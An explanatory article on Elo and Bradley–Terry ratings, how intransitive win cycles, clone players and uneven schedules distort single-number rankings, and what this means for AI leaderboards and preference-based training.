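# Single capability ratings and the intransitive strengths and weaknesses they hide

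## Head-to-head results, single ratings and transitivity

A rating system turns the results of many matches into one number per player, and the player with the higher number should usually win. American chess players have had such ratings since 1960, and the World Chess Federation adopted them in 1970. AI developers now rate their systems the same way, sometimes programs that play Go or poker, but often language models. For language models, a "match" is a pair of answers to the same question, and a person or another model picks the better one.

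Giving each player a single rating assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A, with the highest rating, will usually beat C. This assumption can fail. In rock-paper-scissors, each move beats one of the other two and loses to the other, so no set of ratings can predict all three matchups. A loop like this is called a cycle, and results that contain one are intransitive. Someone who picks the top-rated system from an intransitive group may therefore get one that regularly loses to a lower-rated opponent, and the ratings will not show this.

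### From results to ratings

The starting point is the win matrix, a table of the probability that each player beats each other player. Testers estimate each entry from the share of matches won, usually counting a draw as half a win. B's chance against A is one minus A's chance against B, so a table for n players has n(n−1)/2 separate numbers.

Probabilities do not add up neatly, so most of the theory uses log-odds instead. If p is the probability of a win, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). Log-odds of 0 mean an even match, 1 means a 73% chance of winning, 2 means 88%, and 4 means 98%. The opponent's log-odds are the same number with the opposite sign.

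The Bradley–Terry model is the simplest way to get from ratings to this table: the log-odds of a win equal the difference between the two players' ratings. If A has rating a and B has rating b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

An equivalent version uses no logarithms. Each player has a positive strength, and a player's chance of winning is their share of the two strengths combined, so a player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published this model for chess in the 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*).

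Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, gave chess the system that carries his name. In the form that AI researchers use, Elo's formula is the Bradley–Terry model in different units:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

A 400-point Elo gap means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning, and a 200-point gap means a 76% chance. One unit of log-odds is worth about 174 Elo points. Both formulas depend only on the gap, so adding 500 points to every rating changes no prediction.

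In practice, Elo contributed a way to keep ratings current with little computation. After each match, a player's rating changes by K × (result − expected result), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant such as 32. With K at 32, a player with a 91% chance of winning gains about 3 points for a win and loses about 29 for a loss. A Bradley–Terry fit usually takes all the results at once and finds the ratings that make them most probable. Both procedures produce ratings even when the results contain a cycle, and the next section calculates those ratings.

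### What people use a rating for

The obvious use of a single rating is to rank models. Arena, a website formerly called LMArena, shows visitors answers from two unnamed language models and has them vote for the better one. Its open-source program, *Arena-Rank*, produces every leaderboard on the site by fitting the Bradley–Terry model. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site collects at least 1,000 votes on a model before listing it. The gaps between models can be small. In the code's worked example, which uses votes on models from 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is rated 1124 and OpenAI's o3 is rated 1079. On Elo's scale, a 45-point gap corresponds to the higher-rated model winning 56% of the time.

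Ratings also predict the results of matches that nobody has played. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) treats this as a standard problem alongside ranking. Such predictions are often needed because most pairs of players never meet. The chess data in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) cover about 185,000 players, who could form roughly 17 billion pairs, but each player has only about 125 games. A rating predicts the missing results by adding differences in log-odds along a chain of players. If A leads B by 1 in log-odds and B leads C by 1, then A should lead C by 2 and win 88% of the time.

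Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that the model needs only n−1 numbers to describe n players, while the full win matrix has n(n−1)/2. For the 129 language models in Tang and colleagues' data, that means 128 numbers instead of 8,256. Using so few numbers lets a rating work from few matches, but it also means that a rating can't describe most possible win matrices.

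Ratings can also track progress over time. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuing tournament for language models run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle. The tournament covers ten games, from chess to bargaining, and new models keep joining. To keep the rating scale steady, the organisers anchor it to the average of a set of older, unchanged models. They also use ratings to save money. Once the fitted ratings leave little doubt about which of two models is stronger at a game, the scheduler requests fewer matches between them, and eventually none. This cut the number of matches by about 62%.

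### Three conditions on the results

The Bradley–Terry model describes each player with one number, which requires results to meet a much stricter condition than the mild one people often have in mind when they call results "transitive".

The mildest form of transitivity is weak stochastic transitivity. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) defines it over every set of three players: if A wins at least half the time against B, and B at least half the time against C, then A wins at least half the time against C. Without ties, this means that no cycle exists in which each player beats the next more than half the time. Checking sets of three is enough, because in a complete table without ties any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa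 and Sugasawa, 2026) notes that this is the weakest assumption under which an overall order can agree with every pair.

Strong stochastic transitivity also limits how low some win probabilities can be. If A is favoured over B and B over C, then A's chance of beating C must be at least as high as the larger of A's chance of beating B and B's chance of beating C. Okahara and colleagues also describe a moderate version, in which A's chance of beating C need only be at least as high as the smaller of the two.

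Additivity is stricter still, requiring the log-odds of A against C to equal the log-odds of A against B plus those of B against C. Hamilton and colleagues trace the condition to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1955, and show that it leads to the Bradley–Terry model. If each player's rating is their log-odds against any one reference player, additivity makes the difference between two players' ratings equal the log-odds for that pair. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) state the same condition in terms of cycles. Ratings can reproduce a win matrix exactly if and only if the log-odds of A against B, B against C and C against A sum to zero for every three players.

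One argument for expecting log-odds to add, which Hamilton and colleagues take from Thomas Jech, supposes that A and C can only be compared through B. A counts as better when A beats B and B beats C, C counts as better when both results go the other way, and mixed results are ignored. The odds that A is better than C are then the product of the odds that A beats B and the odds that B beats C, so the log-odds add. Jech thought this the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, a claim Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". The rule is sensible for a match that has not happened, but the results need not follow it when A and C do play.

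A numerical case separates the three conditions. Suppose A beats B with log-odds 2 and B beats C with log-odds 2, so that the favourite wins 88% of the time in both matchups. Only the result of A against C varies:

| Log-odds of A against C | A's chance against C | No cycle | Strong transitivity | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 95% | yes | yes | no |
| 1 | 73% | yes | no | no |
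| −1 | 27% | no | no | no |

The two middle rows contain no cycle, and any reasonable ranking puts A first and C last. But no set of Bradley–Terry ratings reproduces either row, because ratings that match the first two results predict 98% for the third.

The two rows fail for different reasons. The 95% row fails because of the shape of the curve that converts rating gaps into probabilities. Yamasaki's method keeps one number per player but learns the curve from the data, and a curve that gives 88% for one step and 95% for two would fit this row. No curve that rises with the gap can fit the 73% row, because A's rating is further above C's than above B's, yet A beats C less often than it beats B.

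A poor fit to the Bradley–Terry model is weak evidence of a cycle. Tang and colleagues tested the model on eight sets of real results, including chess, Go, tennis and votes on language models, and rejected it on all eight. In most cases, they fitted ratings to one part of the data and tested whether adding those ratings as extra information improved a Bradley–Terry fit to the rest, which it would not do if the model were right. But the model can fail that test without a cycle if its curve relating rating differences to win probabilities has the wrong shape. Elo still often predicted results better than more elaborate systems did. Testing for cycles directly is hard when most pairs have never met, and Toyoda stresses that failing to reject weak transitivity is not positive evidence that it holds.

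### A running example

Later sections return to the example in the last row of the table. Here is its full win matrix, with log-odds in brackets. Each entry is the row player's chance of beating the column player.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 88% (2) | 27% (−1) |
| B | 12% (−2) | – | 88% (2) |
| C | 73% (1) | 12% (−2) | – |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so all six possible rankings of the three players get at least one matchup wrong. The log-odds around the cycle sum to 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, but additivity requires a sum of 0.

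Hamilton and colleagues give a version of the same check that uses plain probabilities. If each pair plays once, the loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A has probability 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.73, or about 57%. The reverse loop has a probability of about 0.4%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two loops would be equally likely.

The example is deliberately less symmetric than rock-paper-scissors, where all three moves receive the same rating, as Balduzzi and colleagues observe. Identical ratings at least look uninformative. Here the two lopsided results favour the order A, B, C, and a fitted rating will follow them. The leaderboard looks normal, with A on top, but it gets the matchup between A and C wrong, since A loses to C nearly three times in four. A scheduler that stops requesting matches once the fitted order seems certain could make this worse, because it might stop requesting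 A against C, the only pairing that shows the problem.

### Uneven scores and cycles

A single number can also hide that a system is good at some tasks and bad at others. *Game Arena* (2026), a report on an early three-game version of the DeepMind and Kaggle tournament, describes models that rank in a clear order within each game, but in a different order from one game to the next. These differences between games don't imply a cycle within any of them.

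A cycle can also occur within a single game, where there are no separate task scores that could be uneven. Balduzzi and colleagues discuss two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go system, and an older Go program named Zen. One version of AlphaGo beat the other 70% of the time, the losing version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the winning version 60% of the time.

In most benchmarks, systems take the same tests instead of playing matches, and the headline figure is usually the average score. Balduzzi and colleagues show that this average serves the same purpose as a rating based on matches. It loses no information about how systems differ if every score equals the system's general skill minus the difficulty of the task. Otherwise, it hides strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks.

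A single rating cannot produce a cycle. Each system gets one number, so if A's rating is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's must be higher than C's, whatever would happen if the systems played each other. A cycle can appear only when somebody compares systems two at a time and keeps the separate results.

The same table of scores can show a tie when scores are averaged and a cycle when systems are compared item by item. *Better than Average* (2021) has a small example in which one system scores 1, 2 and 3 on three test items and another scores 2, 3 and 1. Their averages are equal, but the second system is ahead on two of the three items. If we add a third system that scores 3, 1 and 2, it beats the second system on two items and loses to the first on two. Counting items won therefore gives a cycle, although all three systems average 2.

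Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found the same thing in real benchmark data. They took results for 23 language models on exam questions in 57 subjects and counted each measure as a vote on each pair of models. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Searching through sets of three measures, they found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. These models are old and the search was wide, so the count shows that such cycles are easy to find, not how often a given comparison will contain one. The cycles also reflect a conflict between accuracy, speed and brevity, all of which a user might want, whereas the Go cycle came from programs actually beating each other.

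## How Elo and Bradley–Terry turn a cycle into one number

Elo updates ratings using only the match result and the two players' previous ratings. The ratings don't record which opponents a player beat, so a surprising win over one opponent and a surprising loss to another can cancel out. In a cycle, much of the effect of these surprises cancels out, and the resulting ratings look ordinary.

### Where the ratings settle

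Suppose A, B and C from the running example start with equal ratings and each pair meets equally often. Under Elo, each player's expected score is then one win per round, where a round means playing both opponents once. A averages 0.88 + 0.27 = 1.15 wins per round, B averages 1.00 and C averages 0.85. With K at 32, A gains about 5 points in the first round on average and C loses about 5. A's higher rating raises its expected score, so its next gain is smaller. The gains stop once A's expected score reaches 1.15 per round, with A at about +35 Elo points, B at 0 and C at −35.

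Balduzzi and colleagues prove the general rule. If all pairs meet equally often, ratings stop drifting exactly when every player's predicted total of wins equals the observed total:

sum over opponents j of 1 / (1 + e^(r_j − r_i)) = sum over opponents j of P(i beats j)

Here r_i is player i's rating in log-odds units. The rule holds because each Elo update is a small step that reduces the logistic loss, which penalises giving a low probability to the actual result. The slope of that loss with respect to a player's rating is the player's predicted wins minus their observed wins. A Bradley–Terry fit minimises the same loss over all the results at once, so it gives the same ratings.

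Elo ratings never settle completely, because every new result changes them. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,000 matches between two models and shuffled their order. When the better model's chance of winning was close to 50%, a single ordering could leave the weaker model ahead, especially with a large K. Averaging over at least 100 orderings made the ranking stable. Cycles don't cause this problem, and fitting Bradley–Terry to all the results avoids it because the calculation doesn't depend on match order.

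The cycle causes an error that no amount of averaging removes. The settled ratings predict that A beats C 60% of the time, when A in fact wins 27%. They also predict 55% for A against B and for B against C, when the true figure for both is 88%. Each prediction is wrong by 33 percentage points, but each player's total is right. The following three sets of results all give the same ratings:

| | Running example | What the ratings predict | Reversed cycle |
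|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 88% | 55% | 22% |
| B beats C | 88% | 55% | 22% |
| A beats C | 27% | 60% | 93% |
| Total wins for A, B, C | 1.15, 1.00, 0.85 | 1.15, 1.00, 0.85 | 1.15, 1.00, 0.85 |

In the last column, every matchup has the opposite favourite from the first column. Someone who sees only the ratings +35, 0 and −35 can't tell whether there is a cycle or which way it runs. Ratings can hide even more in larger pools, because the number of matchups grows much faster than the number of ratings.

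Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to eight Go programs, including the three in the previous section's cycle. The ratings were wrong about the favourite in two of the cycle's three matchups. One AlphaGo version usually beat the other, but the ratings gave it only a 41% chance of doing so. They also favoured that version over Zen, which usually beat it.

### Copies of a player

If all pairs meet equally often, ranking players by rating is the same as ranking them by wins. Tang and colleagues prove this by noting that a player's predicted number of wins rises with its rating and equals its observed number, so the player with more wins must have the higher rating. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) states the same result in voting terms, where adding up a candidate's pairwise votes is known as the Borda count.

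A player's win total depends on its opponents. Suppose we add an exact copy of C to the running example, and C and its copy split their matches evenly. B beats each of them 88% of the time, so its total rises to 1.88. A usually loses to each of them and reaches only 1.42, while each C gets 1.35. Although none of the original players has become better or worse, a fresh fit puts B about 82 Elo points above A, where it had been 35 points below. The fit now gives B a 62% chance of beating A, but A still wins that matchup 88% of the time.

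C can also lead the table if the pool has two extra copies of A. C then wins 2.31 of its four matches on average, each A wins 2.15 and B wins 1.24. So any of the three players can come first, depending on who else is in the pool.

This can happen without developers intending it. They often enter several versions of one model, and many training methods produce large families of similar agents. Balduzzi and colleagues warn about population-based training, which repeatedly keeps the better agents in a group and modifies them. If developers use Elo to judge which agents are better, an agent can look strong because the group contains many copies of something it beats.

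Clones also distort ratings when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. A fit to these three players predicts that A beats C about 78% of the time, which is too low. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to 63%, because the many close matches against B outweigh the one lopsided result. As the number of copies grows, the prediction approaches 57%, the value implied by the two close results alone.

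In an example from the same paper, Elo gives A and C equal ratings even though C beats both A and B more often than not and A beats only B. This tie would occur if C won 60% of its games against each opponent and A won 80% of its games against B, because each competitor's win rates would then add up to 1.2 (0.6 + 0.6 for C, 0.8 + 0.4 for A). A's large margin over B would make up for its losing record against C. Some of the rankings that use an equilibrium or a vote don't change when copies of a competitor are added.

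Repeated questions can shift ratings much as repeated players can. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) compared 17 language models on 500 prompts, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro also ranked first. They then added duplicates of prompts on which it did badly, and after they had added 250, it had fallen well down the Elo ranking. The original ranking is doubtful because the model judged itself, but the duplicates alone caused the fall.

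Liu and colleagues also simulated developers trying to maximise their models' ratings. Each new model had to get the highest Elo rating so far on a set of prompts that happened to test some skills more often than others. Over successive rounds, the models improved mostly at those skills, and the range of skills narrowed.

### Who plays whom

Adding a copy of C has much the same effect as having A and B play C more often. So changing how often each pair plays can change the ratings, even when the players stay the same.

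Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) show in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* that Elo still settles in the long run when results contain cycles, in the sense that exactly one set of ratings has an expected change of zero. This requires only that the win probabilities and the schedule stay fixed and that matches connect all the players, directly or through others. But if the log-odds are not additive, these ratings can depend on the schedule.

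Their proof uses schedules with just enough pairings to connect everyone. Such a schedule contains no loops, so the ratings can match every result exactly. The gap between two players who never meet is then the sum of the log-odds along the only chain that connects them. If the log-odds are not additive, some pair of players has two possible chains with different sums, and the rating gap depends on which chain the schedule uses. The running example has three schedules of this kind:

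| Pairings played | Order by rating | Gap from first to last | Prediction for the missing pairing | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C | 695 points | A beats C 98% | 27% |
| B–C and C–A | B, C, A | 521 points | B beats A 95% | 12% |
| C–A and A–B | C, A, B | 521 points | C beats B 95% | 12% |

Each schedule produces a different leader, and in one match the resulting ratings strongly favour the side that usually loses. Other schedules give ratings in between, and Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan call the set of all possible final ratings the "Elotope". When results are additive, this set is a single point, so the schedule makes no difference in the long run.

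If a scheduler stops pairing A with C, the risk mentioned in the previous section, the ratings move towards those in the first row. The predicted chance of A beating C then rises from 60% towards 98%, even though C is actually more likely to win.

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan also propose an index of how far a set of results is from what ratings can represent. It adds 1 to the size of the cyclic part of the log-odds and 1 to the size of the transitive part, then divides the first sum by the second. Values above 1 mean that the cyclic part is larger, and the running example scores about 2.4. Calculating the index requires a win probability for every pair, but competitions rarely have enough matches to estimate them all.

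### Wrong orders without a cycle

A single rating can put players in the wrong order even when there is no cycle. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) describes a family of three-player games in which A beats B and C each with probability γ, and B beats C with probability δ. Both probabilities are above 50%, so the correct order is A, B, C. But if γ is close to 50% and δ is close to 100%, Elo rates B above A.

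A's win total is 2γ and B's is 1 − γ + δ, so B overtakes A exactly when δ is greater than 3γ − 1. If A wins 55% of its matches against each opponent, B overtakes it by beating C more than 65% of the time. If A wins at least two-thirds of its matches against each, B can't overtake it. Bertrand and colleagues propose a disc rating, which gives each player two numbers and can rank these games correctly.

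*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) finds the same pattern using a different approach. Developers often train language models on human choices between pairs of answers, using a Bradley–Terry model to turn the choices into a score for each answer. Xing studies the case where some differences between answers are harder to notice than others. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice equal the true difference in quality multiplied by the attention people pay to it, plus any built-in bias.

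In Xing's example there is no such bias, and answers A, B and C have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0. People easily see that B is better than C but mostly miss what makes A better than either. The resulting log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number. A majority prefers the better answer in every pair. But with C's score set to 0, the fit gives A a score of 8ε/3 and B 10ε/3, so B ranks first.

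When log-odds are small, win probabilities change almost in proportion to them, so matching win totals amounts to averaging each player's log-odds, with a 0 for the player against itself. A averages (ε + ε)/3 = 2ε/3, B averages (−ε + 5ε)/3 = 4ε/3 and C averages (−ε − 5ε)/3 = −2ε. Adding 2ε to each sets C's score to 0 and gives Xing's figures. Xing also finds the reversal at ε = 0.4, where the three majorities are 60%, 60% and 88%, so it doesn't depend on the differences being tiny.

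More votes of the same kind would not help, because the fit already describes the vote totals correctly. Xing also shows that we can't tell from such votes whether a near-even split means that two answers are about equally good or that people missed an important difference. The second case is more worrying for safety, since a subtly harmful answer may be hard to tell from a good one. The example shows that this kind of reversal is possible, but measuring how often it happens would require real votes.

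Both examples satisfy the moderate form of transitivity from the previous section, because A beats C as often as it beats B. They fail the strong form, which would require A to beat C at least as often as B does. Strong transitivity does keep the ratings in the right order if all pairs meet equally often, as Tang and colleagues show, because the better of any two players then has at least as good a record against every opponent.

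An uneven schedule removes even that protection. Tang and colleagues construct a five-player example that satisfies strong transitivity, in which player 2 beats player 3 in 60% of their games and does at least as well as player 3 against everyone else. But player 3 is matched only against player 5, whom it beats 99% of the time, while player 2 is matched only against the strongest player and player 4, whom it beats 70% of the time. Since players 4 and 5 are almost even with each other, beating one 99% of the time implies a much higher rating than beating the other 70% of the time. With unlimited data, the fit rates player 3 more than 600 Elo points above player 2.

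### What the rating still measures

These failures come from using a rating to predict results against particular opponents. A rating can still correctly summarize average results. With the copy of C added, B wins 63% of its matches against the pool and A wins only 47%, so B is the better choice against opponents drawn at random from that pool, even though it usually loses to A.

Elo also has a guarantee that doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry model being true. Tang and colleagues compare Elo's predictions with those of the best fixed ratings anyone could have chosen after seeing all the results. With suitable step sizes, Elo's average loss exceeds that of the fixed ratings by at most a constant times √(N/T), where N is the number of players and T the number of matches. This helps explain why Elo often predicts well on data that clearly violate its assumptions.

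However, the guarantee is only as good as the best single rating, which predicts poorly in a strong cycle. In the running example, the best ratings have an average logistic loss of 0.683, compared with 0.693 for predicting 50% in every match and 0.438 for using the true probabilities. These ratings fairly summarize who wins most often, but they are nearly useless for predicting a particular match.

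Even reading a rating as an average requires care when the schedule is uneven, as it usually is. Tang and colleagues found that highly rated players tend to meet each other, with a correlation between opponents' ratings of 0.40 in online chess and 0.37 in votes on language models. Ratings then have to adjust for the strength of each player's opponents, and that adjustment assumes additivity, which a cycle violates.

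A rating is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the pool and schedule behind it. *When Elo Lies* (2026) found the same problem in Elo scores based on contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, where the same language model could get very different scores depending on which contests the testers chose and the order in which it submitted its solutions. The paper recommends holding both constant, running the test several times and publishing the settings with the score.

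## What makes strengths intransitive

In the running example, A usually beats B and B usually beats C, but A usually loses to C. Having several skills, with each player better at different ones, isn't enough to explain this cycle, because each player's skills can still add up to a single number, which can't produce a cycle.

### Several skills with fixed weights

*Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) suggests describing a football team by its attack, defence and endurance. Suppose attack counts for 50% of a team's overall strength, defence for 30% and endurance for 20%. A team that scores 8, 4 and 5 has a total of 6.2, and a team that scores 5, 8 and 6 has a total of 6.1. The two teams play very differently, but if only the weighted total affects results, we can predict their matches against any opponent from the teams' totals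 alone.

Balduzzi and colleagues considered extending Elo by giving each player a list of skill scores and making the log-odds of a win the difference between the two players' weighted totals. They point out that a weighted total is just one number, so the method is the same as ordinary Elo. Adding more skills or using a more complicated formula doesn't change this, as long as the formula still reduces each player to one number before taking the opponent into account.

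A cycle can therefore arise only if the weights change with the opponent, the task or the judge, or if performance varies from match to match in ways that differ between players.

### Attacks and gaps in defence

Suppose each player has one attack and one gap in its defence. A's attack gets through B's gap, B's gets through C's, and C's gets through A's. Let the players' general strengths be 1/3, 0 and −1/3 in log-odds units, and let an attack that finds a gap add 5/3 to the attacker's log-odds. A then leads B by 1/3 + 5/3 = 2, and B leads C by the same amount. C is weaker than A by 2/3, but its attack adds 5/3, so C leads A by 1. These are the log-odds in the running example.

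Here the weights depend on the opponent, because being able to stop C's attack matters only against players who use it. If A could stop that attack, it would beat C 66% of the time and the cycle would disappear.

The computer game StarCraft II gives players many such choices, because they build armies from units that differ in cost, range and toughness. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) fitted a model to results from professional matches. In the best model, more than 70% of all sets of three players violated strong transitivity. This is limited evidence of cycles, because a set of three can violate strong transitivity without being a cycle. In a win matrix filled in at random, 75% of sets of three would violate it, but only 25% would be cycles.

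Makhijani and Ugander say that large amounts of intransitivity are rare in real competitions. They suggest this is because skilled competitors work on their weaknesses, so a player who is good at one skill tends to be good at the others. Among the 35 characters of the fighting game *Super Street Fighter IV*, they found 476 cycles of three, or 7% of the possible sets of three. Some are probably due to chance, since there were only about 42 games per pair. In the strongest cycle in their fitted model, each character beat the next at least 59% of the time.

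Any player who learns C's attack can exploit this weakness in A, even a player who is otherwise much weaker than A. Competitors fix only the weaknesses they know about, and an AI system that trains mostly against copies of itself may never face the attack that beats it. Superhuman Go programs have lost to opponents that amateurs can beat, as a later section describes.

### Majorities over tasks or skills

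Suppose that we test three agents on three tasks and get these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | A | B | C |
| Task 2 | B | C | A |
| Task 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B on tasks 1 and 3, B beats C on tasks 1 and 2, and C beats A on tasks 2 and 3, so each agent beats the next on two of the three tasks. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the 18th-century French mathematician who found it in elections, where majorities can form a cycle even if every voter has a consistent ranking. Lanctot and colleagues apply the theory of elections to AI by treating each task as a voter.

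Such cycles can arise without a carefully chosen set of tasks. If each of a very large number of tasks is equally likely to rank three agents in any of the six possible orders, the majorities form a cycle about 9% of the time. Real tasks often favour the same agents, which makes cycles less likely.

Comparing two agents by who leads on more tasks can produce a cycle because it ignores the size of each lead. This is equivalent to dividing each lead by its own size, so that every task counts as +1 or −1. A task's weight therefore depends on the gap between the two agents and changes with the opponent.

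The same thing can happen within a single match. In a model that Makhijani and Ugander propose, two players compete on three skills, with some luck in each, and whoever wins at least two of the three contests wins the match. Suppose the players' skills are:

| | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

A leads B by 2 on each of the first two skills and trails by 4 on the third. If these gaps are log-odds, A has an 88% chance of winning each of the first two contests and a 2% chance of winning the third. A's chance of winning the match is 78%, and B has the same chance against C, and C against A. Doubling every skill raises all three chances to 96%. Makhijani and Ugander prove that such chances can get arbitrarily close to 100%, even in longer cycles.

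The two tables have different implications for safety. The agents in the benchmark never meet, so their cycle comes only from counting task wins and could disappear if we averaged their scores instead. Someone who wanted A to fail could give it task 2, where it comes last, but A would be just as weak there if the results contained no cycle. In the three-skill match, A actually loses to C, and other opponents could train to have C's combination of skills.

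### Performance that varies

Cycles are possible even when players have only one skill. Suppose three language models write answers of varying quality, and a perfect judge always picks the better of two answers. A's answers are equally likely to have a quality of 2, 4 or 9, B's 1, 6 or 8, and C's 3, 5 or 7. All three models average 5.

A's and B's answers form nine equally likely pairs. A wins five of them, because its 9 beats all three of B's answers and its 2 and 4 each beat B's 1. B also wins five out of nine against C, and C wins five out of nine against A, so each model beats the next 56% of the time.

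Mathematicians call this example a set of intransitive dice. *Intransitive Dice* (Morrison, 2013) reports that Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła first noticed the effect in 1959, and that Martin Gardner presented a set of four such dice in his column in 1970. Bradley Efron invented that set, in which each die beats the next two-thirds of the time. One of these dice has a 3 on every face. It loses two-thirds of the time to a die with four 4s and two 0s, even though that die has a lower average.

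Variation alone isn't enough to cause a cycle. Makhijani and Ugander show that if each player's performance is a fixed quality plus independent luck, and the luck follows the same distribution for everyone, the player with the higher quality is always the favourite. The Bradley–Terry model is one example. Even if some players are more erratic than others, this doesn't produce a cycle as long as everyone's luck is symmetric, meaning that good and bad surprises of the same size are equally likely. A cycle therefore requires at least some players to have lopsided results, like A, which is usually below average but occasionally excellent.

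There is also a limit to how strong these cycles can be, which comes from Trybuła (1961), in *On the paradox of three random variables*. As Vuksanovic and Hildebrand (2020), in *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities*, restate the result, three players with independent performances can form a cycle only if its three win probabilities satisfy

smallest probability + (product of the other two) ≤ 1

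If all three probabilities equal p, then p + p² is at most 1, so p is at most (√5 − 1)/2, or about 62%. No cycle of this kind can have all three probabilities above that limit.

Three simple players reach the limit. Player A always scores 3. Player B scores 4 with probability 62% and otherwise 1, so it beats A 62% of the time. Player C scores 2 with probability 62% and otherwise 5, so it loses to A 62% of the time. But C beats B whenever C scores 5 or B scores 1, which also happens 62% of the time.

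Longer cycles can be somewhat stronger. *Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox* (Usiskin, 1964) found that the limit is two-thirds for four players and approaches three-quarters as the number of players grows.

Most conceivable cycles of three are too strong to arise this way. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand's calculations imply that if we drew three win probabilities at random between 50% and 100%, about 9% of the resulting cycles would meet Trybuła's condition. The running example doesn't meet it, since 0.73 + 0.88 × 0.88 is about 1.5. Neither does the cycle among Zen and the two versions of AlphaGo, where 0.6 + 0.7 × 1 is 1.3.

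An opponent gains little from a cycle like this. Someone who knows that A is playing can choose C and win slightly more often than not, but C has no special way of making A play badly. For safety, each player's worst results usually matter more than the cycle. If any answer with a quality below 2 would cause serious harm, only B is dangerous, although it usually beats C.

### Judges and prompts with different priorities

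People who compare answers from language models may care about different qualities. Suppose three answers have these scores:

| | Accuracy | Caution | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Three judges each give a different quality a weight of 60% and the other two 20% each. The judge who cares most about accuracy gives answer A 2.4, B 2.0 and C 1.6. The judge who cares most about caution ranks them B, C, A, and the one who cares most about brevity ranks them C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the same point with three people who each have consistent preferences. If we averaged the judges' scores instead of counting their votes, all three answers would tie at 2.0.

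The mix of judges determines whether there is a cycle. If more than half cared most about accuracy, a majority would rank the answers A, B, C. With these three kinds of judge, a cycle appears exactly when each kind makes up less than half of the total. A single judge can also produce a cycle if their priorities change with the prompt, for example from accuracy in questions about code to brevity in requests for a summary. The mix of prompts then matters in the same way as the mix of judges.

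A judge's priorities can also depend on which two answers they are comparing. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) argues that choices that look irrational, including systematic intransitivity, may be better understood as rational choices made in context. For example, suppose a judge looks only at the quality on which two answers differ most, and B beats A on caution, C beats B on brevity, and A beats C on accuracy. This single judge's choices form a cycle, in the opposite direction to the one from the pooled votes.

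Some training methods are now designed to allow for intransitive preferences. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, drops the Bradley–Terry model because it can't represent such preferences. Its method trains a model to win comparisons against a competing model, without first giving each output a score.

Pooled votes can produce a cycle even when none of the answers has a weakness that only a particular rival can exploit. But pooling can also hide a consistent objection. The judge who cares most about caution puts A last, and if that judge is right about a safety problem, the problem is just as serious however the other judges vote.

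### Telling the causes apart

Win probabilities can rule out some causes of a cycle. Suppose that each task, judge or round of performances puts A, B and C in some order. No order can have A above B, B above C and C above A, so each order agrees with at most two of these three rankings. If every pair faces the same mix of tasks and judges, the three win probabilities around the cycle can therefore add up to at most 2. Usiskin's limit of two-thirds each, for three players whose performances need not be independent, is the case where they add up to exactly 2.

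The running example adds up to 2.49 and the Go cycle to 2.3. Varying performance, a mix of tasks and a mix of consistent judges can't explain either total, even together. Something must depend on which two players meet. This is easy to understand in Go, because each player responds to the other's moves.

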